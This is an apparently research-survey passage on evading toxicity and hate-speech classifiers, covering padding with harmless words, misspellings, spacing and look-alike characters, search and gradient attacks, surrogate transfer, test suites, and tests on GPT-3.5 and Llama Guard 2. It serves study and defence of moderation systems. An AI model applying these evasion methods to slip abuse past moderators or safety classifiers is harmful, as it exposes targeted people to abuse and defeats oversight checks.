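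Even words with a weight of zero can lower the score if a model counts each word as a share of the text. Suppose the constant is −3 and the model multiplies the share of "idiot" by 20. In "you are an idiot", the insult is one word in four, so the total is 2 and the score is 0.88. Adding 12 neutral words makes the insult one word in sixteen, so the total falls to −1.75 and the score to 0.15. This dilution may be why random book words hurt the character models almost as much as words taken from the harmless training comments.

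*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) found a similar effect inside neural networks. As the share of harmless words in a toxic text grew, the numbers representing the text moved away from those of other toxic texts and towards those of harmless ones.

Adding words barely affected one model in the 2018 experiment, the three-class logistic regression. Its score fell from 0.50 to 0.48 with common words and to 0.45 with non-hateful ones. The model was trained on the dataset from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), which labels tweets as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. About four fifths of the tweets outside the hate class are offensive. Gröndahl and colleagues reason that everyday words rarely indicate offensive speech, so adding them doesn't move a hateful tweet into the offensive class.

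This explains why the tweets didn't become "offensive", but not why they didn't become "neither", which would also have counted as a miss. The CNN+GRU trained on the same tweets, with the offensive and harmless ones merged into a single class, fell from 0.43 to 0.04. That suggests the third class helped, but the two models also have different designs, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

### The asymmetry argument

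Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the weakness to a difference between what they call presence and prevalence. A comment is hateful if any part of it is hateful, but a classifier labels it according to which class the whole text resembles more. The two classes are also asymmetrical, since a hateful comment can remain hateful after kind words are added, whereas any added hate makes an ordinary comment hateful.

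They state the second half of this argument in two ways. When they introduce the attack, they write only that harmless material "may not" change the status of hate speech, but in their conclusion they write that it should not. Some ordinary uses of language are consistent with the first claim but not the second.

Quotation is the clearest case. Added words can turn the insult "You're an idiot" into a complaint, as in "He wrote 'you're an idiot' and I've reported him." This is also a problem for the first half of the argument, because quoting the insult doesn't make the victim's report abusive. In a harder example from Pajola, an unnamed "he" wants to kill all Jews. Replacing "he" with "Hitler" turns a hateful sentence into a statement about history, yet Perspective scored the two versions 0.95 and 0.92. Pajola concluded that telling them apart takes knowledge that isn't in the text.

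An apology may make a comment only somewhat less toxic. "You're an idiot. Sorry, that was unfair" still contains the insult, but fewer people would leave a discussion over it, which is the criterion in Perspective's definition of toxicity. Irony can cancel an insult altogether. Between friends, the last three words of "You idiot, I love you" make it affectionate. Irony can also turn friendly words into an insult, as in "Great work, genius".

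In all these cases, the added words show who said the insult, whether the speaker takes it back or how the speaker meant it. Fifty random words from a book do none of this. So although the stronger version of the argument would be a poor rule for moderators, the weaker version holds, and it is enough to show that something is wrong with a classifier that random padding can fool.

Gröndahl and colleagues suggested returning to keyword filters. Adding harmless words can't offset a keyword in such a filter, but the filter would still flag the victim's complaint. The researchers had already seen the effect of giving one word too much weight when inserting a swear word into "You are great" raised its Perspective score from 0.03 to 0.82. They also proposed treating hate speech as an anomaly, a rare departure from ordinary speech, but didn't test the idea.

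They also claimed that enough added material can, in principle, force any text classifier to a chosen answer. An exception already existed in spam filtering. Spammers had long used "good word attacks", which pad a message with words typical of legitimate mail. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a spam filter without negative weights, so an added word can never lower the spam score. With that constraint, "thanks" and "love" in the first example above would leave the score at 0.998.

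This protection can reduce accuracy. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, applied the same rule to malware classifiers, then loosened it to recover lost accuracy. A model trained on comments under this rule would also be unable to learn that words such as "reported" or "sorry" can soften an insult.

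It wouldn't stop misspellings either. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), the guarantee holds only if attackers can increase the features the classifier measures but can't decrease them. A single typo in "idiot" breaks this condition because it removes the word from the text.

Pajola found a similar trade-off on the Wikipedia comments, using a classifier made of 100 decision trees. When each tree tested only one feature of a text, appended words had no effect, but the classifier performed worst on clean comments. Deeper trees did better on clean comments but were easier to fool.

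### Repairing the damage

Gröndahl and colleagues tried three defenses. They ran a spell checker on comments with typos and deleted all spaces from the character models' training and test data. They also used adversarial training against every edit, adding an edited copy of each training comment, hateful or harmless, with its original label. Once appended words occur equally in both classes, they give the model little evidence that a comment is harmless.

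The table gives F1 on the edited comments after each repair. The repaired scores come from adversarial training, except those in the spell checker's column.

| Model and training data | Clean, no repair | Typos, spell checker | Typos | Leetspeak | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words added | Non-hateful words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
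| Character perceptron, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| CNN+GRU, general hate speech | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| CNN+GRU, racism and sexism | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| CNN+GRU, Muslims and refugees | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| LSTM, racism and sexism | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
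| Word logistic regression, three classes | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Adversarial training restored most scores to near their original level. It worked especially well against leetspeak, which always changes a word in the same way, so the same altered spellings appear in training and testing. Added spaces are harder to cover because a space can split a word of n letters in n − 1 places. The spell checker also did well on several models, although the team had designed the typos to resist correction.

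Adversarial training did not help word-level models when the attacker removed spaces. Each edited training comment became a very long new word, which could help only if someone posted exactly the same comment again. Character models recovered completely with adversarial training. Deleting spaces from all their data also worked, giving scores of 0.74 and 0.72 whether the attacker added or removed spaces.

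Training on appended words lowered the three-class model's score with non-hateful words from 0.45 to 0.30. Gröndahl and colleagues think the likely cause is the large share of offensive tweets outside the hate class, the same imbalance they credit with protecting the model from added words.

Each retrained model was tested on the same edit it had trained on, so these results apply to a defender who knows which edit is coming. The published figures also don't include the retrained models' performance on clean comments, so it is unknown whether retraining made them worse at classifying those.

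Khieu used a separate program to put missing spaces back before classification. This raised the word-level models' scores from 0.00 or 0.01 to between 0.40 and 0.68, which was 0.03 to 0.10 below their scores on clean text. For comments with normal spacing and "love" inserted, Khieu removed friendly words that broke the grammar of a sentence, which brought every model to within 0.05 of its original score.

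Moh, Moh and Khieu (2020), in *No "Love" Lost*, concluded from this work that classifiers can resist such edits without much retraining. But Khieu, too, applied each repair to comments with the matching edit, and warned that the grammar repair might cause false alarms on neutral text. A separate program would first have to identify the edit. Khieu's best program did this with an F1 of 0.99 when choosing among edits it had seen in training. Gröndahl and colleagues had withheld their code for ethical reasons, so Khieu rebuilt the edits and chose the settings that best matched the published scores. Khieu's attack results therefore do not independently confirm those of 2018.

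### Added words and newer models

The seven classifiers date from 2017 and 2018, and none is a transformer. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023), in *No offence, Bert*, tested appended words on 14 newer classifiers, most of them transformers. Adding up to nine strongly positive words to the phrase "I hate you" brought almost every model's score below 0.5. One BERT model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.30. Another model needed 23 words, and one still flagged the phrase after 252. Perspective's score hardly changed, from 0.90 with one added word to 0.85 with 16. Putting "Text for bot:" before the added words, so that readers would know to ignore them, made little difference to the scores.

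The rest of a comment can easily outweigh a single short phrase, but a larger test gave more mixed results. Across a full set of comments, adding 50 positive words lowered the F1 of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, only from 0.80 to 0.79, while adding 15 positive sentences lowered it to 0.44. Adversarial training restored the score in both cases, but a model trained on added words still missed about a third of the toxic comments when Berezin and colleagues added sentences instead.

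Large language models offer another way round the problem, because a prompt can ask directly whether any part of a text is abusive. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small models numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were toxic. Given one Wikipedia comment at a time, the models flagged 94% to 98% of the toxic ones, but more than half of their flags were false alarms. Given lists, they missed more toxic sentences as the number of harmless ones grew. Dilution therefore still worked to some extent, even though the prompt asked the models to pick out the toxic sentences.

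Newer and larger models have done much better on a related task. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested whether six AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could spot harmful requests hidden in 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text. The padding succeeded at most 5% of the time. However, these were requests to an AI system rather than insults aimed at a person.

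## Automated search for edits that fool fine-tuned transformers

The 2018 experiment applied its six edits without checking how the classifier scored the result. A search attack uses the classifier's scores to decide which word to change and what to change it to. Researchers have used many of these attacks on transformers, which quickly overtook the networks tested in 2018. In 2019, the two best systems in OffensEval, a public competition to detect offensive tweets, were versions of BERT.

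### The search loop

Most search attacks follow the same steps:

1. Score the clean text.
2. Remove each word in turn, score what remains, and rank the words by how far the score falls.
3. Try several replacements for the top word and keep the one that gives the lowest score.
4. If the label hasn't flipped, repeat step 3 with the next word. Stop when the label flips or the allowed changes run out.

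The invented logistic regression from the previous section, with a constant of −3 and weights of 5 for "idiot" and 4 for "stupid", gave "You stupid idiot" a score of 0.998. Removing "idiot" lowers the score to 0.73, removing "stupid" lowers it to 0.88, and removing "you" changes nothing, so the program starts with "idiot". Suppose it tries "fool", which has a weight of 3 and gives 0.98, and "idiiot", an unknown token with a weight of 0, which gives 0.73. It keeps "idiiot", but the text still counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5, so the program moves on to "stupid". "Silly", with a weight of 1, gives 0.12 and "stuupid" gives 0.05, so the program keeps "stuupid" and stops after eight queries.

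Trying every combination would be impossible, because a 20-word comment with 20 possible replacements for each word has 21^20 versions, or about 3 × 10^26. The loop needs at most 421 queries: one for the clean text, 20 for the ranking and 400 for the replacements. However, because it ranks words one at a time, it can miss phrases whose words are offensive only in combination. A variant called beam search keeps several partly edited versions at each step instead of one, which finds more successful edits but takes more queries.

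### Letters, synonyms and look-alikes

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which can rank words by replacing each with the unknown token instead of removing it. It then makes one random letter edit in each of the top-ranked words, such as changing "idiot" to "idoit" or "idixot", until it reaches a fixed limit on edits. It doesn't rescore the text between edits, so it needs few queries but may keep editing after the label has flipped.

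Gao and colleagues tested it on news, reviews and spam, not on toxicity. With up to 30 character edits, it cut the accuracy of a word-level recurrent network by an average of 63% (relative). The same edits to random words cut accuracy by 7%. The type of letter edit made little difference, because almost any misspelling became the unknown token.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) also searches over the replacements. It tries five kinds and keeps whichever lowers the toxicity score most. For "idiot", the five could be "id iot", "idot", "idoit", "1diot" and the near-synonym "fool". In a longer comment, it scores each sentence separately and starts with the most toxic one. It stops if the edited text differs too much in meaning from the original, as measured by a sentence encoder, a model that represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers.

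In 2018, TextBugger fooled Perspective 60% of the time on Wikipedia comments while changing 5.6% of the words. DeepWordBug succeeded 34% of the time and changed 10% of the words. Random edits to 10% of the words succeeded at most 1.4% of the time on three models that Li and colleagues trained themselves. The team reported its findings to the companies whose services it had attacked, and the companies promised fixes in their next versions. The disclosure may also help explain why Perspective later resisted published misspellings better.

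VIPER, from *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019), is often used for comparison, but it makes random edits rather than searching for them. Each character in a text has a set probability p of being replaced by a look-alike. One version finds look-alikes by their Unicode names, so "a" can become any character named as a small "a" with some addition, such as an accent. A simpler version has a single accented substitute for each letter.

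VIPER never queries a classifier, so it can't target insults. It changes each letter with probability p. At p = 0.1, a five-letter insult has a 41% chance of at least one changed letter. At p = 0.4, the chance is 92%, but much of the rest of the comment changes too.

Kahu and Ahuja's attack in *All You Need is "Leet"* ranks words by how much removing each one changes the score, then applies a fixed edit instead of trying alternatives. Before using removal, they tried the simpler method of putting a full stop after every word to get a score for each, since Perspective could score the sentences of a text separately. This failed, as the highest-scoring words were often not the ones that looked most toxic to them, possibly because a word's effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

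They also tested their edited tweets on HateSonar, an open-source logistic regression, using Perspective's scores to choose which words to target. Replacing spaces with underscores changed HateSonar's classification of 67% of the tweets, look-alike characters changed it for 48%, and typos for 21%. An attacker can therefore use one classifier to find the words to target and then fool another.

Their best result, 86.8% on Perspective, came from combining underscores with look-alikes. About 80% of the tweets left the toxic range, and Perspective returned no score for another 7%. Underscores alone moved 79% out of that range, so adding look-alikes mostly increased the number of tweets that Perspective couldn't score. Neither Perspective at that time nor HateSonar was a transformer, so these results don't show how BERT would respond.

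### Attacking BERT through a surrogate

Platforms rarely let outsiders query their classifiers freely, so Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, assumed that the attacker can query only a surrogate. They tested attacks on five targets: NULI and vradivchev, the BERT systems from OffensEval; MIDAS, the best system there without BERT, which takes a vote among a convolutional network and two recurrent ones; Perspective, with a threshold of 0.5; and a list of offensive words. Every target except the word list also served in turn as the surrogate.

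The attack ranks words by the effect of removing each one, then looks up the 20 nearest neighbours of the top word in a set of word embeddings. It tries these as replacements, closest first, and stops as soon as the surrogate labels the tweet as harmless. If none of the 20 works, it keeps the one that lowered the score most and moves on to the next word.

In ordinary word embeddings, a word's nearest neighbours are mostly standard synonyms. To find replacements more likely to evade classifiers, Rusert and colleagues collected 13 million deleted tweets and discarded those that their classifiers flagged as offensive. They reasoned that many of the remaining 8.5 million were abusive tweets that had got past classifiers but not past users or moderators, although people delete tweets for other reasons too. Further training the embeddings on these tweets moved evasive spellings closer to the words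 they disguise. Across 59 offensive words, the nearest neighbour that evaded Perspective ranked 11th on average before this training and 3rd after it. For "despicable", the misspelling "dispicable" rose from third to first.

The first test set, OLID, contains 240 offensive tweets. The table gives the percentage of these that each target still caught after an attack with the tuned embeddings. Rusert and colleagues call this accuracy, but it is recall because it leaves out harmless tweets.

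| Surrogate | NULI (BERT) | vradivchev (BERT) | MIDAS | Perspective | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61 | 69 | 66 | 68 | 54 |
| NULI | – | 23 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| vradivchev | 22 | – | 36 | 42 | 36 |
| MIDAS | 43 | 40 | – | 45 | 41 |
| Perspective | 39 | 32 | 38 | – | 41 |

NULI caught 61% of the 240 tweets before they were edited and 22% after the attacker edited them to fool vradivchev. Roughly 64% of the tweets NULI had caught now escaped, although the attacker never queried NULI. When a system was tested on tweets edited to fool it, its accuracy fell close to zero.

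The two BERT systems were the best surrogates for each other, which suggests that they share weaknesses. Edits that fooled MIDAS transferred less well. Rusert and colleagues also tried ordinary embeddings and choosing words by a network's attention weights, which indicate how heavily it relies on each word. Across all versions, the drops ranged from 11 to 46 points. Choosing words by removal usually worked better than using attention. With the tuned embeddings, for example, NULI dropped 26 points on average with removal and 17 with attention.

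The fall to 22% may slightly exaggerate what an attacker with only a surrogate could do. Rusert and colleagues had used NULI, among others, to filter the deleted tweets, so the tuned embeddings came from text that had already passed NULI's filter. Most of the fall didn't depend on the deleted tweets, though, since NULI still fell to 33% with ordinary embeddings and the same surrogate.

The drops were larger on SOLID, a newer set with about 3,000 offensive tweets, where they ranged from 33 to 69 points. There was also more room for a drop, since four of the five systems had caught at least 93% of the unedited tweets. With vradivchev as the surrogate, NULI's detection rate fell from 96% to 42%, a loss of 56% of its original catches, which is slightly less than on OLID. With NULI as the surrogate, vradivchev lost 74% of its original catches, up from 67% on OLID.

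The team also retrained the NULI and MIDAS designs on Reddit comments that moderators had removed. On this data, NULI, the BERT system, was easier to fool than MIDAS. NULI caught 92% of the unedited comments and lost 37 to 42 points when they were edited, while MIDAS caught 99% and lost 25 to 35 points.

### Why the 2018 edits failed against BERT

Rusert and colleagues also retried some of the edits from 2018 on the OLID tweets. They left out typos and leetspeak, and they put a space after every character, whereas Gröndahl and colleagues had put one inside each content word. The table gives the drop in percentage points, and a negative number means the system caught more tweets than before.

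| Edit | NULI (BERT) | vradivchev (BERT) | MIDAS | Perspective | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces added | −6 | 8 | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| Spaces removed | −6 | 8 | 66 | 34 | 0 |
| "Love" added | 0 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Spaces removed, "love" added | 0 | 14 | 64 | 38 | 0 |

Removing the spaces and adding "love" had defeated the word-level models of 2018. The same edit lowered MIDAS's score by 64 points but did not lower the score of NULI, a transformer. The word list's score did not fall either, so NULI's result does not show that transformers are robust to such edits.

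NULI, vradivchev and the word list all use a word segmenter, a program that splits a run of letters into the most likely sequence of words. It turns "youareanidiotlove" back into "you are an idiot love" before BERT or the word list processes it. MIDAS had no segmenter, and adding one roughly halved its loss. Wunderlin's classifier, built on multilingual BERT without a segmenter, flagged almost no posts once the spaces were removed.

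Adding "love" alone lowered vradivchev's score as much as adding "love" and removing the spaces. The segmenter handled the missing spaces but could not detect that "love" had been added. NULI's gain of 6 points, about 14 tweets, isn't necessarily an improvement. The test included only offensive tweets, so a system that flagged more tweets of every kind would also score higher.

Preprocessing can also make a transformer easier to fool. Before passing a tweet to BERT, vradivchev deletes common function words, which reduces "you are an idiot" to "idiot". An attacker who replaces that one word changes BERT's entire input. NULI keeps the function words and adds context by converting emojis into English phrases. Rusert and colleagues think this difference explains why the search attack lowered vradivchev's score by 37 points on average and NULI's by only 26. They didn't test this by removing the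 preprocessing steps, and the two systems may differ in other ways.

The claim that transformers are robust is only partly true. Complete systems built around BERT withstood the spacing edits, largely because of an ordinary preprocessing program. The search attack gets past that program because it replaces one word with another without changing the spacing.

At p = 0.4, VIPER cut NULI's accuracy by 54 or 55 points, more than any of the surrogate attacks did. A simple step that converts look-alike characters back to plain letters removed most of this effect, but it would not help against synonym substitutions.

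### Searching with the target's own scores

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) introduces ToxicTrap, an attack for cases where the attacker can query the target itself. It combines DeepWordBug's ranking by unknown token with letter edits, look-alikes and the 20 nearest synonyms. Each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the edited text must be similar enough to the clean text, as measured by a sentence encoder.

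Some classifiers give a comment several labels at once, such as "insult" and "threat". Removing one label isn't enough to make the comment pass as benign, so ToxicTrap adds the score for "benign" to 1 minus the score for each toxic label and searches for edits that raise the total. It succeeds when "benign" scores above 0.5 and every toxic label scores below 0.5.

Bespalov and colleagues attacked three classifiers. Two were built on DistilBERT and trained on Jigsaw's comments, one to assign a single label and the other to assign several. The third, built on BERT, sorts tweets into hateful, offensive and benign.

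| Target | Basic loop: success | Queries per text | Beam search: success | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, single verdict | 99% | 48 | 99.7% | 659 |
| DistilBERT, several labels | 99% | 49 | 99.5% | 756 |
| BERT, tweets | 72% | 48 | 90% | 442 |

Synonyms accounted for most of the attack's success. Without letter edits or look-alikes, the basic loop still succeeded 97%, 96% and 67% of the time, so a spell checker would remove only a small part of the threat.

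The tweet classifier was harder to fool, possibly because of its training data rather than because it used BERT. About 83% of its training tweets were hateful or offensive, compared with about 5% of the comments used to train the DistilBERT models. A model trained on few abusive examples tends to flag a comment only when the evidence is strong, so changing one word can be enough to switch the label back to "benign". Before any edits, the single-verdict model caught only 60% of the toxic comments, while the tweet classifier caught 97%.

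In one example, ToxicTrap replaced the last word of "The village idiot" with a cruder insult, and the toxicity score fell from 0.93 to less than 0.001. Other examples are less convincing. When Bespalov and colleagues used a language model to suggest replacements, the new words fit the sentence but not the original meaning, and in one tweet an insult became "child". Even the recommended version, which uses synonyms, changed "girls" to "females" in a tweet that was offensive because of other words. Automatic checks alone can't distinguish edits that keep the meaning, as this one did, from edits that remove the insult, so the published success rates probably include some texts that the classifier correctly labeled non-toxic.

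### What a high success rate measures

A success rate of 99% means that the program could find a working edit for 99% of the comments the classifier had caught, not that 99% of disguised insults get through. If each edit had an independent 3% chance of fooling the classifier, a program that tried 40 edits would succeed 70% of the time, compared with 3% for someone who tried only one.

ToxicTrap's basic loop made about 48 queries per text and received an exact score each time, while Coral's default settings gave a commenter one chance to rewrite. Few people would delete each word of an insult in turn to measure its effect. Most would use a disguise they already know, so their success rate should be much lower than ToxicTrap's. It should still be higher than the roughly 1% that Li and colleagues got from random edits, because people know which word is the insult.

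Search attacks thus come close to measuring the worst case for a given set of allowed edits, but not exactly, since the basic loop missed many edits to tweets that beam search found. The worst case matters even when people don't run a search themselves, because they can copy an edit that someone else's search has found.

### Gradient attacks on newer classifiers

An attacker who can download a classifier can use its gradients to find edits instead of testing them one by one. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, calculated how a text's embeddings would have to change to increase the classifier's error, then replaced words with real words whose embeddings were close to those targets. One edit changed "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" to "your terms are consistent with those of most imbeciles", which kept the insult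 but stopped the classifier from classifying the sentence as toxic.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked BERT and RoBERTa models trained on two datasets: Jigsaw's comments and ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. The attack flipped the label of 68% of the Jigsaw texts for BERT and 33% for RoBERTa, and 69% and 61% of the ToxiGen texts. They report that the attacks reduced every model to near-zero accuracy, but they measured this only on texts for which the attack had already succeeded.

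The Jigsaw results are also little help in judging how well the attack hides abuse. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic, but the attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times, so at least 4,443 of those successes (88%) must have been harmless comments misclassified as toxic. About half of the ToxiGen texts were toxic, so those results are more relevant to evasion, although they also combine both kinds of error.

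The same study included Llama Guard 2, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024 to label text as safe or unsafe. It classified 69% of the clean ToxiGen statements correctly, and the gradient attack against it succeeded 80.5% of the time. Edits that fooled the BERT and RoBERTa models fooled Llama Guard 2 at most 15% of the time. Edits had transferred far better between NULI and vradivchev, which are both BERT systems, though that test used a different attack and different data. The low transfer rate gives Llama Guard 2 little protection, because anyone who downloads the model can attack it directly.

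## Fixed test suites for transformers and large language models

A search attack generates different texts for each classifier, so its success rate depends on the search as well as the classifier. A functional test suite gives every classifier the same texts. Each test covers one ability, such as recognising a threat or a misspelled word, and consists of short sentences with an agreed label. The results can show why a classifier misses a text, which a single score for a mixed collection of comments can't. For example, if a classifier flags a sentence that begins "Death to all" but misses the same sentence when it begins "Deathto all", the missing space must be the cause.

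### HateCheck's spelling tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, the test suite that most later ones are modelled on. They interviewed 21 people who deal with online hate at 16 organisations, reviewed earlier research and listed 59 abilities a classifier might need. They kept 29 that they could test with English sentences whose labels people would agree on.

Eighteen of the tests contain hate speech, defined as abuse aimed at a protected group, such as women or Muslims, or at a person for belonging to one. The other 11 contain similar sentences that aren't hateful, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". "You make me sick" counts as non-hateful because it doesn't target a group, although a toxicity classifier might reasonably flag it.

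Most sentences come from templates that a program fills with the names of seven groups. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the team dropped every template that had produced a disputed sentence. That left 3,728 sentences, averaging about nine words each.

Five of the tests disguise hate speech with altered spelling. Röttger and colleagues ran the suite on two BERT models, one trained on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000. They also tested Perspective, using its identity-attack score with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a commercial service from Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of hateful sentences that each system caught in the winter of 2020–21. The first row averages the 13 tests with normal spelling.

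| Spelling | Example | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | hate | 83 | 73 | 95 | 7 |
| Swapped letters | haet | 70 | 59 | 89 | 11 |
| Missing letters | cancr | 59 | 48 | 74 | 0 |
| Missing spaces | Deathto all | 68 | 51 | 80 | 14 |
| Added spaces | k i l l | 44 | 38 | 74 | 23 |
| Leetspeak | sh1t | 48 | 44 | 68 | 16 |

Across the five spelling tests, the BERT models caught 57% and 47% of the sentences, about 26 percentage points less than with normal spelling. Perspective caught 76%, a drop of 19 points. Added spaces and leetspeak reduced the BERT models' detection the most. BERT reads "k i l l" as four one-letter tokens, none of which means anything by itself.

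These drops are approximate, because the disguised sentences aren't exact copies of the normally spelled ones. SiftNinja did better on the disguised sentences, catching 13% of them and 7% of the others. More than half of the normally spelled sentences it caught came from the test for slurs, so perhaps the spelling tests contain more slurs.

HateCheck has no harmless sentences with altered spelling, so a classifier that flagged every misspelled sentence, including "I haet Mondays", would score 100% on all five spelling tests.

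### Harmless sentences with the same disguise

*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) filled this gap for one kind of disguise, the replacement of letters with emoji. Its test suite, HatemojiCheck, contains 3,930 short English sentences, most of them with emoji. One of the suite's seven tests covers letter replacement, such as a boxed zero for "o". It includes both hate speech and harmless sentences disguised this way, such as "I hate d0gs" or a complaint about people who use a disguised slur. To label both kinds correctly, a classifier has to distinguish them by meaning.

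Perspective caught 59% of the hateful sentences in this test. It caught only a few percentage points more when the same slurs were spelled normally, so the altered spelling explains few of its misses. It also flagged 43% of the complaints about slurs.

Replacing a group's name with an emoji cut the share of hateful sentences that Perspective caught from 98% to 14%. Perspective caught 93% of hateful sentences with or without a friendly emoji at the end. But it also flagged 56% of sentences that called a group "inspiring", which suggests that its decisions depended more on the group's name than on the opinion expressed.

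### Asking a large language model

In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) ran both suites on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They gave the model a definition of hate speech based on HateCheck's, asked whether a statement fitted it, and told the model to answer only "Yes" or "No".

GPT-3.5 flagged 97% to 100% of the hateful sentences in each English test with normal spelling and 99% to 100% in each spelling test. The spelling changes that had lowered BERT's score by 26 points therefore made no measurable difference to GPT-3.5's. However, GPT-3.5 also flagged 21% of HateCheck's non-hateful sentences, so it might have flagged the altered sentences because of their odd spelling.

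The emoji test helps separate the two explanations. GPT-3.5 caught every disguised slur, but it flagged only 28% of harmless sentences like "I hate d0gs" and 48% of complaints about disguised slurs. A model that treated odd spelling as a sign of hate would have flagged nearly all the sentences in both groups.

The errors on complaints probably have little to do with spelling, since GPT-3.5 flagged 59% of the normally spelled sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it. The errors on sentences like "I hate d0gs" are harder to explain. GPT-3.5 never flagged HateCheck's normally spelled negative sentences about objects, such as one about cauliflower, so the disguised spelling may have made it more likely to flag a sentence. But some of the disguised sentences may be about groups such as accountants, and GPT-3.5 flagged 24% of HateCheck's normally spelled attacks on unprotected groups. Overall,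 it seems to have recognized most of the disguised words but labeled too many sentences hateful.

Friendly emoji lowered GPT-3.5's detection rate much more than misspellings did. The model caught 99% of hateful sentences without an emoji but only 64% of those that ended with one, such as a pair of raised hands. This resembles the effect of adding "love" to an insult and is the opposite of Perspective's result. GPT-3.5 often gave the emoji too much weight.

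The prompt may also affect these results. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) gave three open language models differently worded definitions of hate speech and tested the models on HateCheck and two other datasets. The wording changed the scores, but a definition that helped one model didn't always help another.

### The same tests in German and Polish

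*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to ten more languages. Native speakers adapted the sentences instead of translating them word for word. The team tested XLM-T, a multilingual transformer, after fine-tuning it on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts, so it had seen no labelled hate speech in German or Polish. Das and colleagues later ran GPT-3.5 on the same sentences. The table gives the percentage of hateful sentences caught.

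| Spelling | German, XLM-T | German, GPT-3.5 | Polish, XLM-T | Polish, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (average) | 84 | 99 | 71 | 98 |
| Swapped letters | 89 | 100 | 69 | 97 |
| Missing letters | 83 | 100 | 73 | 94 |
| Missing spaces | 81 | 99 | 72 | 84 |
| Added spaces | 86 | 100 | 58 | 91 |
| Leetspeak | 94 | 99 | 72 | 93 |

Disguising the text had almost no effect in German. In Polish, added spaces lowered XLM-T's score by 13 points, while the other edits made little difference. GPT-3.5 did worse in Polish than in German, especially on sentences with missing spaces, and gave no usable answer for 5% of those sentences.

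Other teams have written versions for Hindi, in *HateCheckHIn* (2022), and for languages of Southeast Asia, in *SEAHateCheck* (2026).

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but newer models still miss some abuse. *Harder to Defend* (2026) reports that four kinds of disguise applied to Chinese text had average attack success rates of 64% to 68% against GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 models. Those attacks also made the abuse less direct, and for GPT the disguise added less than 3 percentage points to the success rate.

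### Disguising one word or all of them

XLM-T caught 94% of the German leetspeak sentences. But in Wunderlin's 2022 tests on 2,550 German posts, neither Perspective nor the classifier built on multilingual BERT caught any of the 213 hateful posts after they were converted to leetspeak.

The table gives F1 on the hateful class. For the BERT classifier, Wunderlin also counted a post as flagged if the model labelled it merely offensive, because the model almost never used its "hate" label.

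| Edit | Perspective | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Typos | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Some spaces added | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| All spaces removed | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Leetspeak | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Spaces between all letters | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The main difference is probably how much of the text changes. HateCheck's examples disguise one word and leave the rest of the sentence readable, whereas Wunderlin's program replaced every a, e, i, o and s in the post. Perspective gave exactly the same score, 0.07, to 1,155 posts after this edit and to 1,655 posts with spaces between all the letters, so it had apparently stopped distinguishing between them.

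Wunderlin checked this explanation by disguising one hateful post in stages. The clean post scored 0.95. Changing one letter in each of two important nouns raised the score to 0.97. Changing every eligible letter in one noun and half of those in two others lowered it to 0.61, and disguising the whole post lowered it to 0.33. Wunderlin writes that only the last version fell below the threshold, but the threshold was 0.65, so the version that scored 0.61 did too. One post can't show how many changes an attacker usually needs, but it suggests that disguising a few well-chosen words can be enough.

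The typos also caused false alarms. The BERT classifier stopped flagging 262 of the 454 posts it had originally flagged but began flagging 457 others, which raised the total to 649. Most of the flagged posts were harmless. A suite whose misspelled sentences are all hateful can't detect such false alarms.

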